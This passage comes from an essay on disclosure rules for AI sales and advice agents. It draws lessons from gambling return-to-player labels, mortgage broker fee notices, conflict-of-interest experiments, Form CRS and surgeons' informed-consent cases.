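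Gambling regulators use a different number. *Live-odds gambling advertising and consumer protection* explains that British gambling machines must display their "return to player", which is 100% minus the average share of bets the machine keeps. A machine that keeps 10% has a return to player of 90%, which could also be stated as a "house edge" of 10%.

The two labels are equivalent, but the first is easier to misread. A player who brings £100 may take "90%" to mean that she will go home with about £90. That is true on average only if she bets each pound once. If she keeps betting whatever she has left, she will have about £35 on average after ten rounds, since each round leaves her with 90% of the previous amount. "This machine keeps 10% of every bet" makes it more obvious that the cost grows with each bet, though she would still have to calculate the total.

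Presentation can matter even when the number stays the same. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* found that graphs helped people judge scratch cards whose payback percentages differed by only half a percentage point, although the gambles were hypothetical. *Live-odds gambling advertising* gives less reason to expect labels to work in general, because people struggle with complex probabilities and a label does not easily correct their mistakes. It still supports giving numbers, since some football bets are more than fifty times worse than others and bettors have no way of seeing this. The British gambling industry's slogan, "when the fun stops, stop", contains no numbers, and *Sludge, dark patterns and dark nudges* reports that independent tests found it did not reduce gambling.

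A CFD firm could rephrase its warning in similar ways. Suppose the firm's 10,000 active clients deposited €60 million during the year and lost €18 million of it. "27% of accounts did not lose money" states the same fact as the official 73%, but sounds like an invitation to trade. "Clients kept 70% of the money they deposited" sounds almost like a good result. "Clients lost €1,800 each on average" would probably alarm more people than the other versions or the official one. ESMA avoided flattering versions by prescribing the sentence and letting the firm fill in only the number.

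A game's maker can calculate return to player from the game's design before anyone has played, which is an advantage over a loss rate. Nobody can calculate a broker's loss rate or a bargaining AI's results this way, because both depend on what customers do.

### A loss rate for an AI sales agent

For the car dealer, the warning might read, "64% of people who bought a car through this AI system in the past 12 months paid more than the market price for a similar car." Most of the difficulty is in defining "market price". Trading losses can be measured against zero because a trader could have kept her money, but a car buyer has to pay something, so somebody has to decide what a fair price would have been.

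The dealer could not use the average price its own system obtains as the standard, because roughly half of the buyers would pay more than that however hard the system bargained. It could use the prices its human staff obtain, but if its salesmen are ruthless, the resulting figure would be falsely reassuring. Other dealers' prices for similar cars would be a better standard. The sentence should also include the size of the difference, such as "by €400 on average", since the worst fault of the CFD warning is that it omits the size of losses.

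To calculate it, the dealer would need:

- the full price of each sale, including fees, finance and extras
- the age, mileage and condition of each car, and prices for similar cars elsewhere
- a record of every negotiation, including those that ended without a sale
- the version of the system and the instructions it was using at the time.

The record of failed negotiations helps inspectors catch a dealer that improves its figure by changing which customers it counts. Regulators have the same worry about professional clients. A dealer could pass its most trusting customers to a salesman halfway through the chat, so that their purchases no longer counted as the system's. An inspector could notice this only if the dealer had to keep the conversations that the system began but did not finish.

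The version matters because a yearly average suits a product that stays the same. If the provider had replaced the model in October, a buyer in November would read a figure that mostly described the old model. If the dealer restarted the count with each new model, it would have too few sales to measure. ESMA had new brokers use a range taken from the whole industry. Dealers with new models could do the same, but a dealer whose own figure was worse than the range would then have a reason to change models often.

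## Disclosing what mortgage brokers and advisers are paid

A dealer could publish a loss rate without revealing what its AI system was trying to achieve. Instead of performance, rules for mortgage brokers and financial advisers often require them to disclose what they earn from a recommendation. This is a purpose disclosure by a human counterparty, since a broker who earns more from a more expensive loan has a reason to recommend it. Researchers have tested such disclosures for more than twenty years, and in several experiments people would have done better without them.

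### The cheaper loan that looked dearer

An American mortgage broker finds a loan for a borrower, and a separate lender provides the money. In the early 2000s, lenders paid brokers a premium when a borrower accepted a higher interest rate than the lender required. On a $100,000 loan, an extra three quarters of a percentage point earned a premium of about $2,500. The broker could use it to cut the borrower's fees or keep it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was concerned that brokers were keeping it, and that borrowers didn't compare offers because they believed the broker was already shopping around for them. In 2002, HUD proposed that brokers disclose the premium on the standard form that lists a loan's costs.

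Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the idea for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where both were economists. Interviewers in eight shopping malls showed 517 people, all of whom had recently taken out a mortgage or were looking for one, the cost forms for two loans. Each person identified the cheaper loan and then chose one. Three randomly assigned groups saw forms with the notice, each in a different version, and two control groups saw forms without it. In the main test, the loans had the same interest rate and monthly payment and differed only in their fees:

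| | Loan G (broker) | Loan R (direct lender) |
|---|---|---|
| Origination charge before the premium | $4,300 | $1,500 |
| Premium from the lender | −$3,100 | $0 |
| Origination charge the borrower pays | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Other charges | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $2,200 | $2,500 |

Loan G is $300 cheaper. The control groups did not see the first two rows, so they compared $1,200 with $1,500, and about 90% of people in those groups identified the cheaper loan. Only 63 to 72% of those who saw the notice did. A borrower who stops at the first row sees $4,300 for Loan G and $1,500 for Loan R, and may conclude that Loan G costs $2,800 more. The direct lender may earn just as much from Loan R, but the form shows a premium of zero because HUD's proposal covered only brokers.

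The confusion also affected people's choices. In the control groups, 85% and 94% chose the cheaper loan, and at most 3% chose the more expensive one. With the notice, 60 to 70% chose the cheaper loan and 16 to 27% the more expensive one. In a second test, where both loans cost the same, 57% of people who saw HUD's original version of the notice chose the direct lender's loan and 5% chose the broker's, although the forms identified the loans only by letters. Neither moving the notice to the second page nor using wording by the FTC's own staff solved the problem.

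Afterwards the interviewers read the notice aloud and asked what it meant. By Lacko and Pappalardo's rough classification, a quarter of the people who had seen it explained it correctly. Of that quarter, 55% had answered both cost questions correctly, compared with 88% of the control groups, who had never seen the notice. Some of the quarter may only have paraphrased the notice without understanding it, but this is still a poor result for a disclosure.

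The test put the notice at a disadvantage because the broker's loan was never the more expensive one, so a bias against it could only do harm. The loans also had equal interest rates, which left out the borrowers HUD was most worried about, those paying too high a rate. The notice had little room to help, because the ordinary cost figures were enough for about 90% of people. But the forms were shorter than real ones, so people were more likely to read the notice than they would be in a pile of mortgage papers. Woodward and Hall (2012) examined real loans on which federal disclosures showed the broker's entire revenue, and found that many borrowers still paid well above the best price, though they might have paid even more without the disclosures.

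A rule on AI sellers could repeat HUD's mistake. Suppose the law required AI systems to disclose the dealer's profit but exempted human salesmen. The car buyer might get an offer of €13,800 from an AI system, which discloses that the dealer earns €1,100, and an offer of €14,000 from a salesman across town, who discloses nothing about profit. She could easily choose the more expensive car because she can't see that seller's profit. Requiring disclosure from everyone who sells the same thing would avoid this problem, but most proposed AI disclosure rules cover only AI.

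### How disclosure changes advice

A borrower can at least check a broker's figures against another offer. Someone who relies on an adviser's judgement has less to check, and disclosure may also change the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes the best-known experiment, in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned money for accuracy. Advisers gave them an estimate first, and some advisers gained when the guess was too high. The experiment found that people didn't discount this advice enough even when they knew about the conflict of interest, and that advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed.

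Suppose, for illustration, that the jar holds $18. An adviser with a hidden interest says it holds $21, and the guesser settles on $20. If the adviser has to disclose the interest, he says $25. The guesser sensibly takes off $3 instead of $1, but her guess of $22 is further from the truth. The researchers give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may feel that a warning makes it fair to mislead, and they may also inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it.

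Later experiments found that disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people more likely to follow bad advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, paired strangers in Pittsburgh and let one person in each pair choose between two lotteries with small prizes. Lottery A was plainly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. The other person gave advice, and in most pairs received a prize only if the chooser picked lottery B. When advisers had to keep this incentive secret, 42% of choosers picked B, compared with 76% when advisers had to disclose it in writing.

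The disclosure was true and the choosers apparently understood it, but it left them worse off. They had the full list of prizes, rated A as more attractive on average, and trusted the advice less after the disclosure. But they also felt more uncomfortable about rejecting the advice, because they now knew that the person in front of them would miss out on a prize if they did. Sah and colleagues compare this to giving money to a beggar whom one would have crossed the street to avoid. Larger prizes, including a $50 voucher, did not remove the effect. With these prizes, 30% chose B without disclosure and 75% chose it with disclosure.

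How people learned about the conflict greatly affected their choices. In one experiment, 77% chose B when the adviser disclosed the conflict. When the written instructions disclosed it instead, 60% chose B if the adviser knew people had been told, and 43% if the adviser did not know. Privacy also helped. In another experiment, 71% chose B in front of an adviser who had disclosed the conflict, but only 41% stuck with B after the adviser had left and they could change their minds. Some pressure seems to remain after the meeting, since people who made their only choice in private picked B more often after a disclosure (42%) than without one (12%).

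The evidence that disclosure makes advice worse is less consistent. In the first lottery experiment, 88% of the advisers who disclosed their conflict recommended B, compared with 77% of those who hid it. In the experiment on private decisions, disclosing advisers recommended B less often. Neither difference was statistically significant. Advisers can inflate an estimate of a jar's value much more easily than they can slant a choice between A and B, which may explain why the coin experiment found a clearer effect.

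Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results conflict. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas real advisers are often biased without knowing it. Cain ran the coin experiment, so he has a stake in this argument, but it would help explain why the British campaign card, which exposed a deception, worked better than the bookshop's "Sponsored" labels.

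### Which effects need a human adviser

People can make the mistake with the two loans without an adviser. They misread a form, and they would misread it just as easily in a chat window. Failing to discount biased advice enough doesn't seem to depend on the adviser being human either. A number is hard to ignore once heard, and a buyer who knows that an AI works for a car dealer still doesn't know whether to subtract €200 or €2,000 from its valuation.

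Disclosure can also make an adviser look more expert. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure of a conflict as a sign of expertise, which made the blog more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. The readers never met the blogger, so the same thing could happen with a chatbot. A customer might read a legal disclosure such as "This assistant is a partner of twelve leading banks" as a recommendation.

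The pressure to comply should be much weaker with an AI, because declining its advice takes no prize away from anyone in the room. *Insinuation Anxiety* describes the related worry that refusing advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation of dishonesty, but few people would mind insulting a chatbot. However, the wording of a disclosure could bring the pressure back. In the Osaka bargaining experiment, almost everyone accepted a low offer from an AI when its earnings could go to another participant. A notice such as "Marta, who set up this assistant, earns €150 if you buy today" would be an accurate purpose disclosure, but it would also be a request for a favour. Showing the notice privately in the browser, without any employee's name, would be safer.

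It is less clear whether an AI would exaggerate more after a disclosure. A model has no obvious need to ease its conscience, although it may imitate people who do. Researchers could test this by telling a model that customers know about its commission and seeing whether its advice changes. The company that deploys the model still has the usual strategic motive. It could try ten versions of its sales assistant on customers who had all read the notice and keep the version that sold the most. This would have the same effect as an adviser's exaggeration, even if nobody decided to exaggerate.

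### The case against mandated disclosure

Some critics would expect results like these. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, and concluded from a survey of the research that such laws regularly fail. They accept that information sometimes helps people, but they object to laws that make one party give the other a standard set of facts in the hope that the recipient will choose well.

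They think the technique fails because too many things have to go right. A legislature has to pick the right facts, the company has to report them properly, and the customer has to notice them, understand them and work out what to do. If each of these five steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, all five would succeed only 33% of the time. Many people also don't want to make the decision. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of their later book, cites their example of a study in which half of patients wanted the doctor to choose the treatment.

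Each new disclosure also takes attention away from the others, and the book counts 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think simplifying them would not solve the problem, because a complicated decision stays complicated however short the form is. They also object that disclosure displaces better regulation, because a legislature can require a notice and then claim to have dealt with the problem.

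The objection about the chain is strong against a disclosure that has to teach people something difficult, but weaker when one short fact is enough, such as that the broker may not be looking for the cheapest loan. Lacko and Pappalardo suggested such a statement instead of disclosing the premium, but their experiment was not designed to measure how well it works.

Bubb agrees that disclosure often fails, but he thinks researchers should test which disclosures work rather than presume against all of them. He also points out that some disclosures aim to influence people's quick reactions without teaching them anything, so the book's main criticism doesn't apply to them. The auction experiment may be an example, since a few words about the opponent changed people's bids without convincing them. But a notice that works this way should push people in the right direction, and it isn't obvious that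 the one in the auction did. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* goes further than Bubb and argues that the book ignores many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

Disclosure might also work by embarrassing the people who have to make it, even if no customer reads it. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises research on drug companies' payments to doctors, which gives this idea mixed support. After Massachusetts passed a disclosure law, doctors prescribed fewer branded antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, but also fewer generic ones, so it is hard to tell whether patients benefited. A federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

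### Forms that people could read

The best reply to the critics came from the economists who had found the broker notice harmful. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, threw out the existing federal mortgage forms and designed a new one from scratch, with all the main costs on the first of three pages. They then gave 819 recent borrowers either the existing forms or the prototype for two hypothetical loans and asked up to 25 questions. The average score was 61% with the existing forms and 80% with the prototype. These are some of the errors:

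| Borrowers who failed to identify | Existing forms | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| The total of the up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| The penalty for refinancing in two years' time | 68% | 44% |
| The loan amount | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans was cheaper | 37% | 24% |
| A large final ("balloon") payment | 30% | 30% |

The prototype raised scores by 22 points for complicated loans and 16 points for simple ones, which is evidence against the claim that simplification can't help with complicated decisions. Borrowers with subprime loans, which lenders make to people with weaker credit, gained about as much as other borrowers. But nearly a quarter of people still misidentified the cheaper loan. Critics could also fairly call it a failure that the prototype didn't help the 30% who overlooked the balloon payment, since someone who makes that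 mistake could lose her house.

Nobody in this study took out a loan, so it can't show whether borrowers with the better form would have paid less. The closest result is that the share who identified the cheaper loan rose from 63% to 76%. In the 2003 test, borrowers who mistook the more expensive loan for the cheaper one often chose it too, so clearer costs should lead to some better choices. But in the lottery experiments, people knew which option was better and took the other one, so understanding the options didn't guarantee a better choice.

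The testing of Form CRS, a summary of services, fees, conflicts of interest and legal duties that American investment firms have to give their clients, shows how easy it is to measure comprehension badly. RAND, a research organisation, surveyed 1,816 people about a draft of the form for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). PLANSPONSOR reports that the survey collected people's opinions of the draft and their own assessment of how well they understood it. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers* (2018), nearly 90% thought the form would help them, and 75% said it had helped them understand the terms and conflicts. In follow-up interviews, however, people had trouble applying what they had read.

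The 75% is therefore not comparable with the 80% for the mortgage prototype, which came from questions with right and wrong answers. Consumer Federation of America (2018) and other advocacy groups commissioned a separate test, which found that the draft confused investors and might mislead them. These groups were critics of the SEC's plan, but RAND's interviews suggest the same thing.

The SEC adopted a revised form, which firms then filled in themselves. In December 2021, BenefitsPRO reported that SEC staff had reviewed many of the completed forms and found them full of jargon. Careful testing of a template achieves little if each firm can write the difficult parts itself, so regulators have reason to prescribe the wording, as they do with loss-rate warnings. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce later supported checking whether the forms worked as intended, according to InvestmentNews' *Fiduciary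 advocates call on SEC to fix Form CRS*.

### A duty to act in the client's interest

Form CRS was meant to explain, among other things, that some financial professionals owe their clients more than others do. Investment advisers in the United States are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to put the client's interests ahead of their own. Brokers have not necessarily had the same duty, though the SEC introduced the form alongside Regulation Best Interest, a rule that raised the standard for their recommendations.

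Suppose a client has $50,000 to invest. Two funds hold the same shares, but fund A charges 0.2% a year and fund B charges 1.2%, and fund B pays the adviser an $800 commission. If the law requires only disclosure, the adviser can recommend B as long as he mentions the $800, and the client has to work out that B will cost her about $500 a year more. Under a duty of loyalty, he has to recommend A unless he can give a good reason why B suits her better. The duty protects her even if she reads nothing, and she can sue him if she later finds out he broke it.

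Regulators can also remove the conflict of interest. Since 2011, US rules have barred lenders from paying a mortgage broker more for a loan with a higher interest rate, so the premium that HUD wanted brokers to disclose no longer exists in that form. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) argues for a general shift from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them.

A duty of loyalty has drawbacks too. Advisers who can't earn commissions have to charge clients directly, and some clients will go without advice or have fewer advisers to choose from. The duty is also hard to enforce against a human adviser, because he may sincerely believe that fund B is better, and nobody can prove that the $800 persuaded him.

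It might be easier to prove that commissions affect advice when the adviser is an AI. An auditor could give the system the same 1,000 client descriptions twice and change only which fund pays the commission. If it recommends fund B to 300 clients when A pays and to 520 when B pays, the commission is affecting its advice. A provider could also withhold commission information from the system, which nobody can do with a human adviser who knows what he earns. But the provider would have to withhold it from every part of the system. In the headphone simulation, the model that made the recommendations had no information about who the sponsor was, and the questions still steered shoppers to the sponsor's product.

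An AI that presents itself as an adviser, such as a shopping assistant or a financial planner, could reasonably have a duty to act in its client's interest, and a warning about its sponsors would be a poor substitute. But if the car dealer's system had to act in the buyer's interest, it would have to offer her the lowest price the dealer would accept, €13,000, and no dealer would use it. A seller may bargain for itself, so the buyer needs to know whom the system works for. Telling her "This system works for the dealer and does not have to give you the best price" would be more useful than telling her the dealer's profit on the car. But many readers of Form CRS failed to grasp the difference between someone who must act in a client's interest and someone who need not, so that sentence would need testing on buyers first.

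## Telling patients how experienced their surgeon is

Doctors must act in their patients' interest, but the law still requires a surgeon to obtain informed consent before operating, meaning that the patient agrees after learning what the operation involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. A few American courts have had to decide whether the patient should also be told how good the surgeon is. That information would be a performance disclosure about a human being, and these cases are the nearest legal precedent for telling people how well an AI bargains or persuades.

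### Two standards for what a doctor must disclose

The professional standard requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same situation, while the patient standard requires them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know before deciding.

*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., is the classic American statement of the patient standard. In 1959, Jerry Canterbury, aged 19, had an operation on his spine for back pain. The surgeon did not tell him that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis. When his mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon answered "not anymore than any other operation". The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he lost the use of the lower half of his body. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. The surgeon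 testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad medical practice because it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

Most American courts that had considered the problem would have asked whether doctors customarily disclosed such a risk. The D.C. Circuit doubted that any real custom existed, and suspected that doctors called as witnesses would give their own opinions instead. It also thought that a patient's right to decide would mean little if the medical profession controlled what she knew. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if it is "material", meaning that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding. Doctors can leave out dangers that everybody knows about, such as infection. They can also stay silent in an emergency, or when the news would seriously harm the patient, but not merely because she might refuse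 the treatment.

The UK Supreme Court settled the question the same way for Britain in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. When a diabetic woman gives birth, the baby's shoulders have a 9 to 10% chance of getting stuck. Her obstetrician did not mention this, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician thought serious injury very unlikely, and believed that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen, which a caesarean would have prevented.

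The Scottish courts applied the professional standard and rejected Montgomery's claim. They considered the relevant risk to be that of a grave injury, which was tiny (less than 0.1% for oxygen loss of this kind), rather than the 9 to 10% chance of an emergency. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. It adopted the patient standard and added a rule from Australian law that a doctor must also disclose a risk that he knows, or should know, would matter to the particular patient. In the Australian case, the operation could blind a woman in one eye, and she was already blind in the other.

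The UK Supreme Court also held that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, because its importance depends on how it would affect the patient's life and what alternatives she has. A doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by getting her signature on a form.

Companies that object to disclosure often reason like Montgomery's obstetrician, who withheld information because she expected it to change her patients' minds. Under the patient standard, that expectation is good evidence that she should have disclosed it. A car dealer who fears that buyers will leave once they know how well his AI system bargains evidently thinks they would find the information significant. Buyers might still leave because they misunderstand the disclosure, as the borrowers who misread the mortgage broker's notice did, but that is a reason to improve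 the wording.

The choice of disclosure standard would matter even more for AI than it does for surgery, because doctors at least have professional bodies that tell them to inform patients. If car dealers had to disclose only what a reasonable dealer discloses, and no dealer published its AI system's results, then no dealer would have to publish them.

### The surgeon who said "dozens"

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996) applied the patient standard to a surgeon's ability. Donna Johnson had an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, at the back of her brain. Richard Kokemoor, a neurosurgeon near her home, recommended an operation to clip it. According to her witnesses, she asked how often he had done this operation, and he said "several" times, then "dozens" and "lots of times". He had operated on aneurysms at that spot only twice, and never on a large one like hers.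 The 30 aneurysm operations he had done during his training were all of a type that her experts considered much easier.

The jury heard several figures for the risk that such an operation would kill or seriously impair the patient:

| Source of the figure | Risk |
|---|---|
| Kokemoor's statement to Johnson, according to her witnesses | 2% |
| Kokemoor's expert witnesses | 5–10% |
| Published results of one of the world's best aneurysm surgeons | 10.7% |
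| Medical literature that Kokemoor had read beforehand | about 15% |
| Johnson's experts, for a surgeon with his experience | 20–30% |

Kokemoor's 2% was a real figure, which he said was the average for aneurysm operations of all kinds. He also said he had told Johnson that her own risk was higher, though he could not say by how much. An accurate average can mislead badly if it covers mostly easier cases. A dealer would mislead buyers in the same way by saying that they pay its AI system €100 more on average, if people in a hurry paid €600 extra and everyone else paid nothing extra.

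The 2% also distorted the comparison with doing nothing. Kokemoor testified that he had put the risk of the aneurysm bursting at 2% a year. On his figures, the operation was no more dangerous than one year of waiting. But if the operation carried a 25% risk, Johnson could have waited about 14 years before the total chance of a burst reached 25%. The comparison is rough because the aneurysm was growing and a burst is not the same as death or impairment.

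Kokemoor clipped the aneurysm successfully, but the operation left Johnson unable to walk and impaired her vision and speech. She dropped her claim that he had operated carelessly, so the trial was only about what he had told her. The jury found that he had not informed her adequately, and that a reasonable person who knew the facts would have refused to let him operate.

On appeal, Kokemoor argued that the jury should not have heard about his inexperience, other surgeons' results, or the better-equipped hospitals to which he could have sent Johnson. He wanted a clear rule that doctors must disclose the risks of a treatment but not the risks of a particular doctor, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused to adopt one. If an operation has a 10% risk in general but a 40% risk with an inexperienced surgeon, the court saw no logic in requiring that surgeon to disclose only the 10% figure, when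 the 40% figure is far more relevant to his patient. It reasoned that when surgeons' success rates differ substantially, a choice between surgeons is a choice between treatments. Kokemoor also pointed out that Johnson knew she could go elsewhere. The court replied that this was irrelevant because he had given her the impression that it made no difference who operated, although the Mayo Clinic, 90 miles away, had more experienced surgeons.

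This precedent is narrow. The court decided that the trial judge could let the jury hear the evidence, but said that doctors would not always have to give patients comparative statistics. The operation was among the hardest in neurosurgery, Johnson had asked about Kokemoor's experience, and Kokemoor had chosen to explain the risk in numbers. In a footnote, the court cited work on how unreliable statistics about individual doctors can be.

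The 20 to 30% was an expert's estimate for surgeons like Kokemoor, because two operations were too few to measure his own rate. A surgeon whose true risk is 25% has a 56% chance of getting through two operations without a disaster, so Johnson would have learned almost nothing even from a perfect record. Disclosure should be easier for AI in this respect, because a provider can test a system in thousands of simulated negotiations before its first real one, although real customers may behave differently.

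### Courts that refused or hesitated

Other American courts have been unwilling to go as far. In *Whiteside v. Lukson* (1997), a surgeon had learned to remove gallbladders by keyhole surgery in a two-day class, where he practised on three pigs. When Rosetta Whiteside agreed to the operation, he had never done it on a human, and he did not tell her so. He had done two by the time he performed hers, and he damaged her bile duct. The jury found that he had not been careless but had failed to obtain informed consent. The trial judge overturned the finding on consent, and the Washington Court of Appeals agreed, because it thought the duty to inform patients covered only facts about the treatment. It worried that a broader duty might entitle patients to know about a surgeon's finances or even his medical school grades.

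In *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied the same principle to a patient who had asked about her surgeon's experience. Cloma Duttry said that her surgeon claimed to do her operation about once a month, when he had done it nine times in five years. The court held that a surgeon's experience is irrelevant to informed consent whether or not the patient asks about it, because the test is what a reasonable patient would want to know, regardless of what a particular patient asks. One judge dissented because he could not see how Duttry had given informed consent when she had asked and received an answer that implied sixty operations instead of nine. The majority pointed out that she might still sue for misrepresentation. Pennsylvania's legislature later widened informed consent by statute, according to FindLaw's *Health Law Legislation*.

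The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Howard v. University of Medicine & Dentistry* (2002) took a middle course. Joseph Howard and his wife said that a surgeon had claimed to have done about 60 operations like his in each of the past eleven years, or 660 in all. The surgeon denied saying this, and testified that he had done "a couple dozen" in his career. The operation failed and, according to the lawsuit, left Howard paralysed in all four limbs. The New Jersey court noted that it had never required doctors to describe their experience, and it did not decide whether they should. But it held that a serious misrepresentation can invalidate a patient's consent if the patient proves two things:

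1. The surgeon's true level of experience could have substantially increased the risk of the harm that occurred.
2. A reasonable person who knew about the increased risk would have refused the operation.

This test deals with the worry about medical school grades. A patient could complain about them only if she could show, with expert evidence, that low grades made the operation substantially more dangerous. A similar test would keep AI disclosures short. The number of parameters in the dealer's model would fail at the first step unless somebody could show that it affected prices. A measured difference of €400 would pass, and a reasonable buyer might well go elsewhere because of it.

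The courts disagree mainly about surgeons who say nothing, and less about those who lie, since Pennsylvania would let a deceived patient sue under a different legal claim. Whiteside's surgeon, the only one of the four who had kept quiet, won. The reasoning in Johnson's case against Kokemoor would support a duty to volunteer the information, but Johnson had asked for it, so the court did not have to decide whether that duty exists. Applied to AI companies, these cases support a duty to answer questions truthfully much more strongly than a duty to give unprompted notices.

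The Wisconsin Legislature's *2013 Wisconsin Act 111* (2013) later replaced the patient standard with the professional one, so a doctor must disclose only what a reasonable doctor in the same or a similar specialty "would know and disclose under the circumstances". Karls-Ruplinger (2014), in *Duty of Physicians to Inform Patients*, a memo for the legislature, says the state's courts had applied the patient standard since at least 1975. The law firm Axley's *Medical Malpractice* (2014) attributes the change to a more recent decision, Jandre, rather than to Kokemoor's case.

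Johnson might still win part of her case today. Kokemoor's own experts testified that they would tell a patient about their experience if she asked, and one considered it mandatory, so by their account a reasonable doctor would have answered her truthfully. A patient who didn't think to ask would have a harder time. Any rule that relies on questions has this serious weakness, because the people who know least about a risk are the least likely to ask about it.

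### What patients understand after consenting

A duty to disclose does little good if patients don't understand what they hear. Most of the research on this comes from clinical trials, which test treatments on volunteers who have given informed consent. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of what these volunteers, or the parents of child volunteers, understood. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested people's knowledge with a questionnaire.

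| What participants understood | Combined estimate (Tam and colleagues) | Lowest and highest results (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 54% and 96% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 7% and 100% |
| Chance decided which treatment they got (randomisation) | 52.1% | 10% and 96% |

A quarter of the participants did not understand that taking part was voluntary. Only 54.9% could name a risk, and Tam and colleagues found no improvement over 30 years. Understanding also differs widely between groups. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary.

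Some of these figures probably make consent look worse than it was. Several researchers questioned people months or years later, when they may have forgotten things they once understood. The studies also asked different questions in different ways, which accounts for some of the wide ranges. The 100% figure for risks came from people who could look up the answers in the consent form.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think patients in routine care probably understand less than trial volunteers, because doctors may explain things to volunteers more thoroughly. Their guess is reasonable, but they had no data on it, and trials also involve ideas, such as placebos, that few ordinary patients have to learn.

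People are also poor judges of their own understanding, and those who wrongly think they have understood have no reason to ask questions. In an Argentine study of 105 patients, 51.4% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when the researchers tested them. Most said they had read the whole consent form.

In a 2004 review of attempts to improve consent to research, Flory and Emanuel found that extra time talking with a member of staff worked best, and that videos and rewritten forms had less consistent effects. Decision aids, which set out a patient's options and the likely results of each, also leave patients better informed on average than ordinary care does. Better forms can help too, as the redesigned mortgage form did.

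In teach-back, the patient explains the matter in her own words and the doctor corrects any mistakes. One study in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review did something similar with a questionnaire originally meant to teach people about a malaria vaccine trial. At least 93% in each group knew they could leave the trial, although most of the participating parents in Mali could not read. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the questionnaire.

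An AI could do this easily. Before any bargaining, the dealer's system could ask the buyer, "Who do I work for?" and correct her if she answered "both of us", much as Porat checked that people understood his pricing rule. The dealer would have little reason to write a good question, so a regulator would have to write it.

### When New York published surgeons' results

Knowing her surgeon's results would have helped Johnson most before she chose him. In the early 1990s, New York State began publishing the death rates of individual surgeons' patients after heart bypass operations.

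Raw death rates would be unfair to surgeons who take the sickest patients, so the state adjusted the rates. In this kind of adjustment, a statistical model uses facts such as age and heart function to estimate each patient's chance of dying. Suppose the model predicts six deaths among a surgeon's 200 patients, but four die, and the state's average death rate is 2.5%. The surgeon had two thirds of the expected deaths, so her adjusted rate is two thirds of 2.5%, or about 1.7%.

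Some studies found that results improved after New York began publishing them. But in 2003, the economist David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which also published results, with those in other states. They concluded that publication had led doctors and hospitals to avoid sicker patients, who did worse as a result.

Both findings could be true. A surgeon's death rate covers only the people she operates on, so it can fall because she operates better or because she turns away the patients most likely to die. Adjusting the rate for patients' risk reduces the temptation to turn them away but can't remove it, because a surgeon can notice risks that the model leaves out. Suppose the model puts a frail man's chance of dying at 5%, but his surgeon can tell that it is closer to 15%. If she operates on many such patients, about three times as many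 will die as the model predicts. Refusing them improves her published rate, even if surgery is their best chance.

An AI that gives advice could raise the same problem. If a debt-advice chatbot had to publish the share of its clients who were out of debt after two years, its owner could improve the figure by turning away the most desperate people. This is less worrying with car dealers, because buyers can usually go to another dealer if one turns them away.

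### How far the comparison with a surgeon goes

The most important difference is loyalty. The D.C. Circuit based the duty to disclose partly on the patient's trust in her doctor, which creates obligations "beyond those associated with armslength transactions". A surgeon may therefore have to tell a patient that another hospital would be safer. Buying a car is an arm's-length transaction, and nobody expects a dealer to recommend a cheaper competitor. On this reasoning, medical law supports disclosure mainly for AI systems that present themselves as advisers.

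The other ground is the patient's right to decide for herself. The UK Supreme Court observed that people now widely see patients as holders of rights and as consumers who make choices. A car buyer is a consumer too, whatever the seller's loyalties, but courts developed this right to protect people's control over their own bodies, and overpaying by €400 is a much smaller harm. However, a patient who misunderstands a disclosure still has a doctor who is trying to help her, while nobody on the seller's side has a duty to correct a buyer's misunderstanding.

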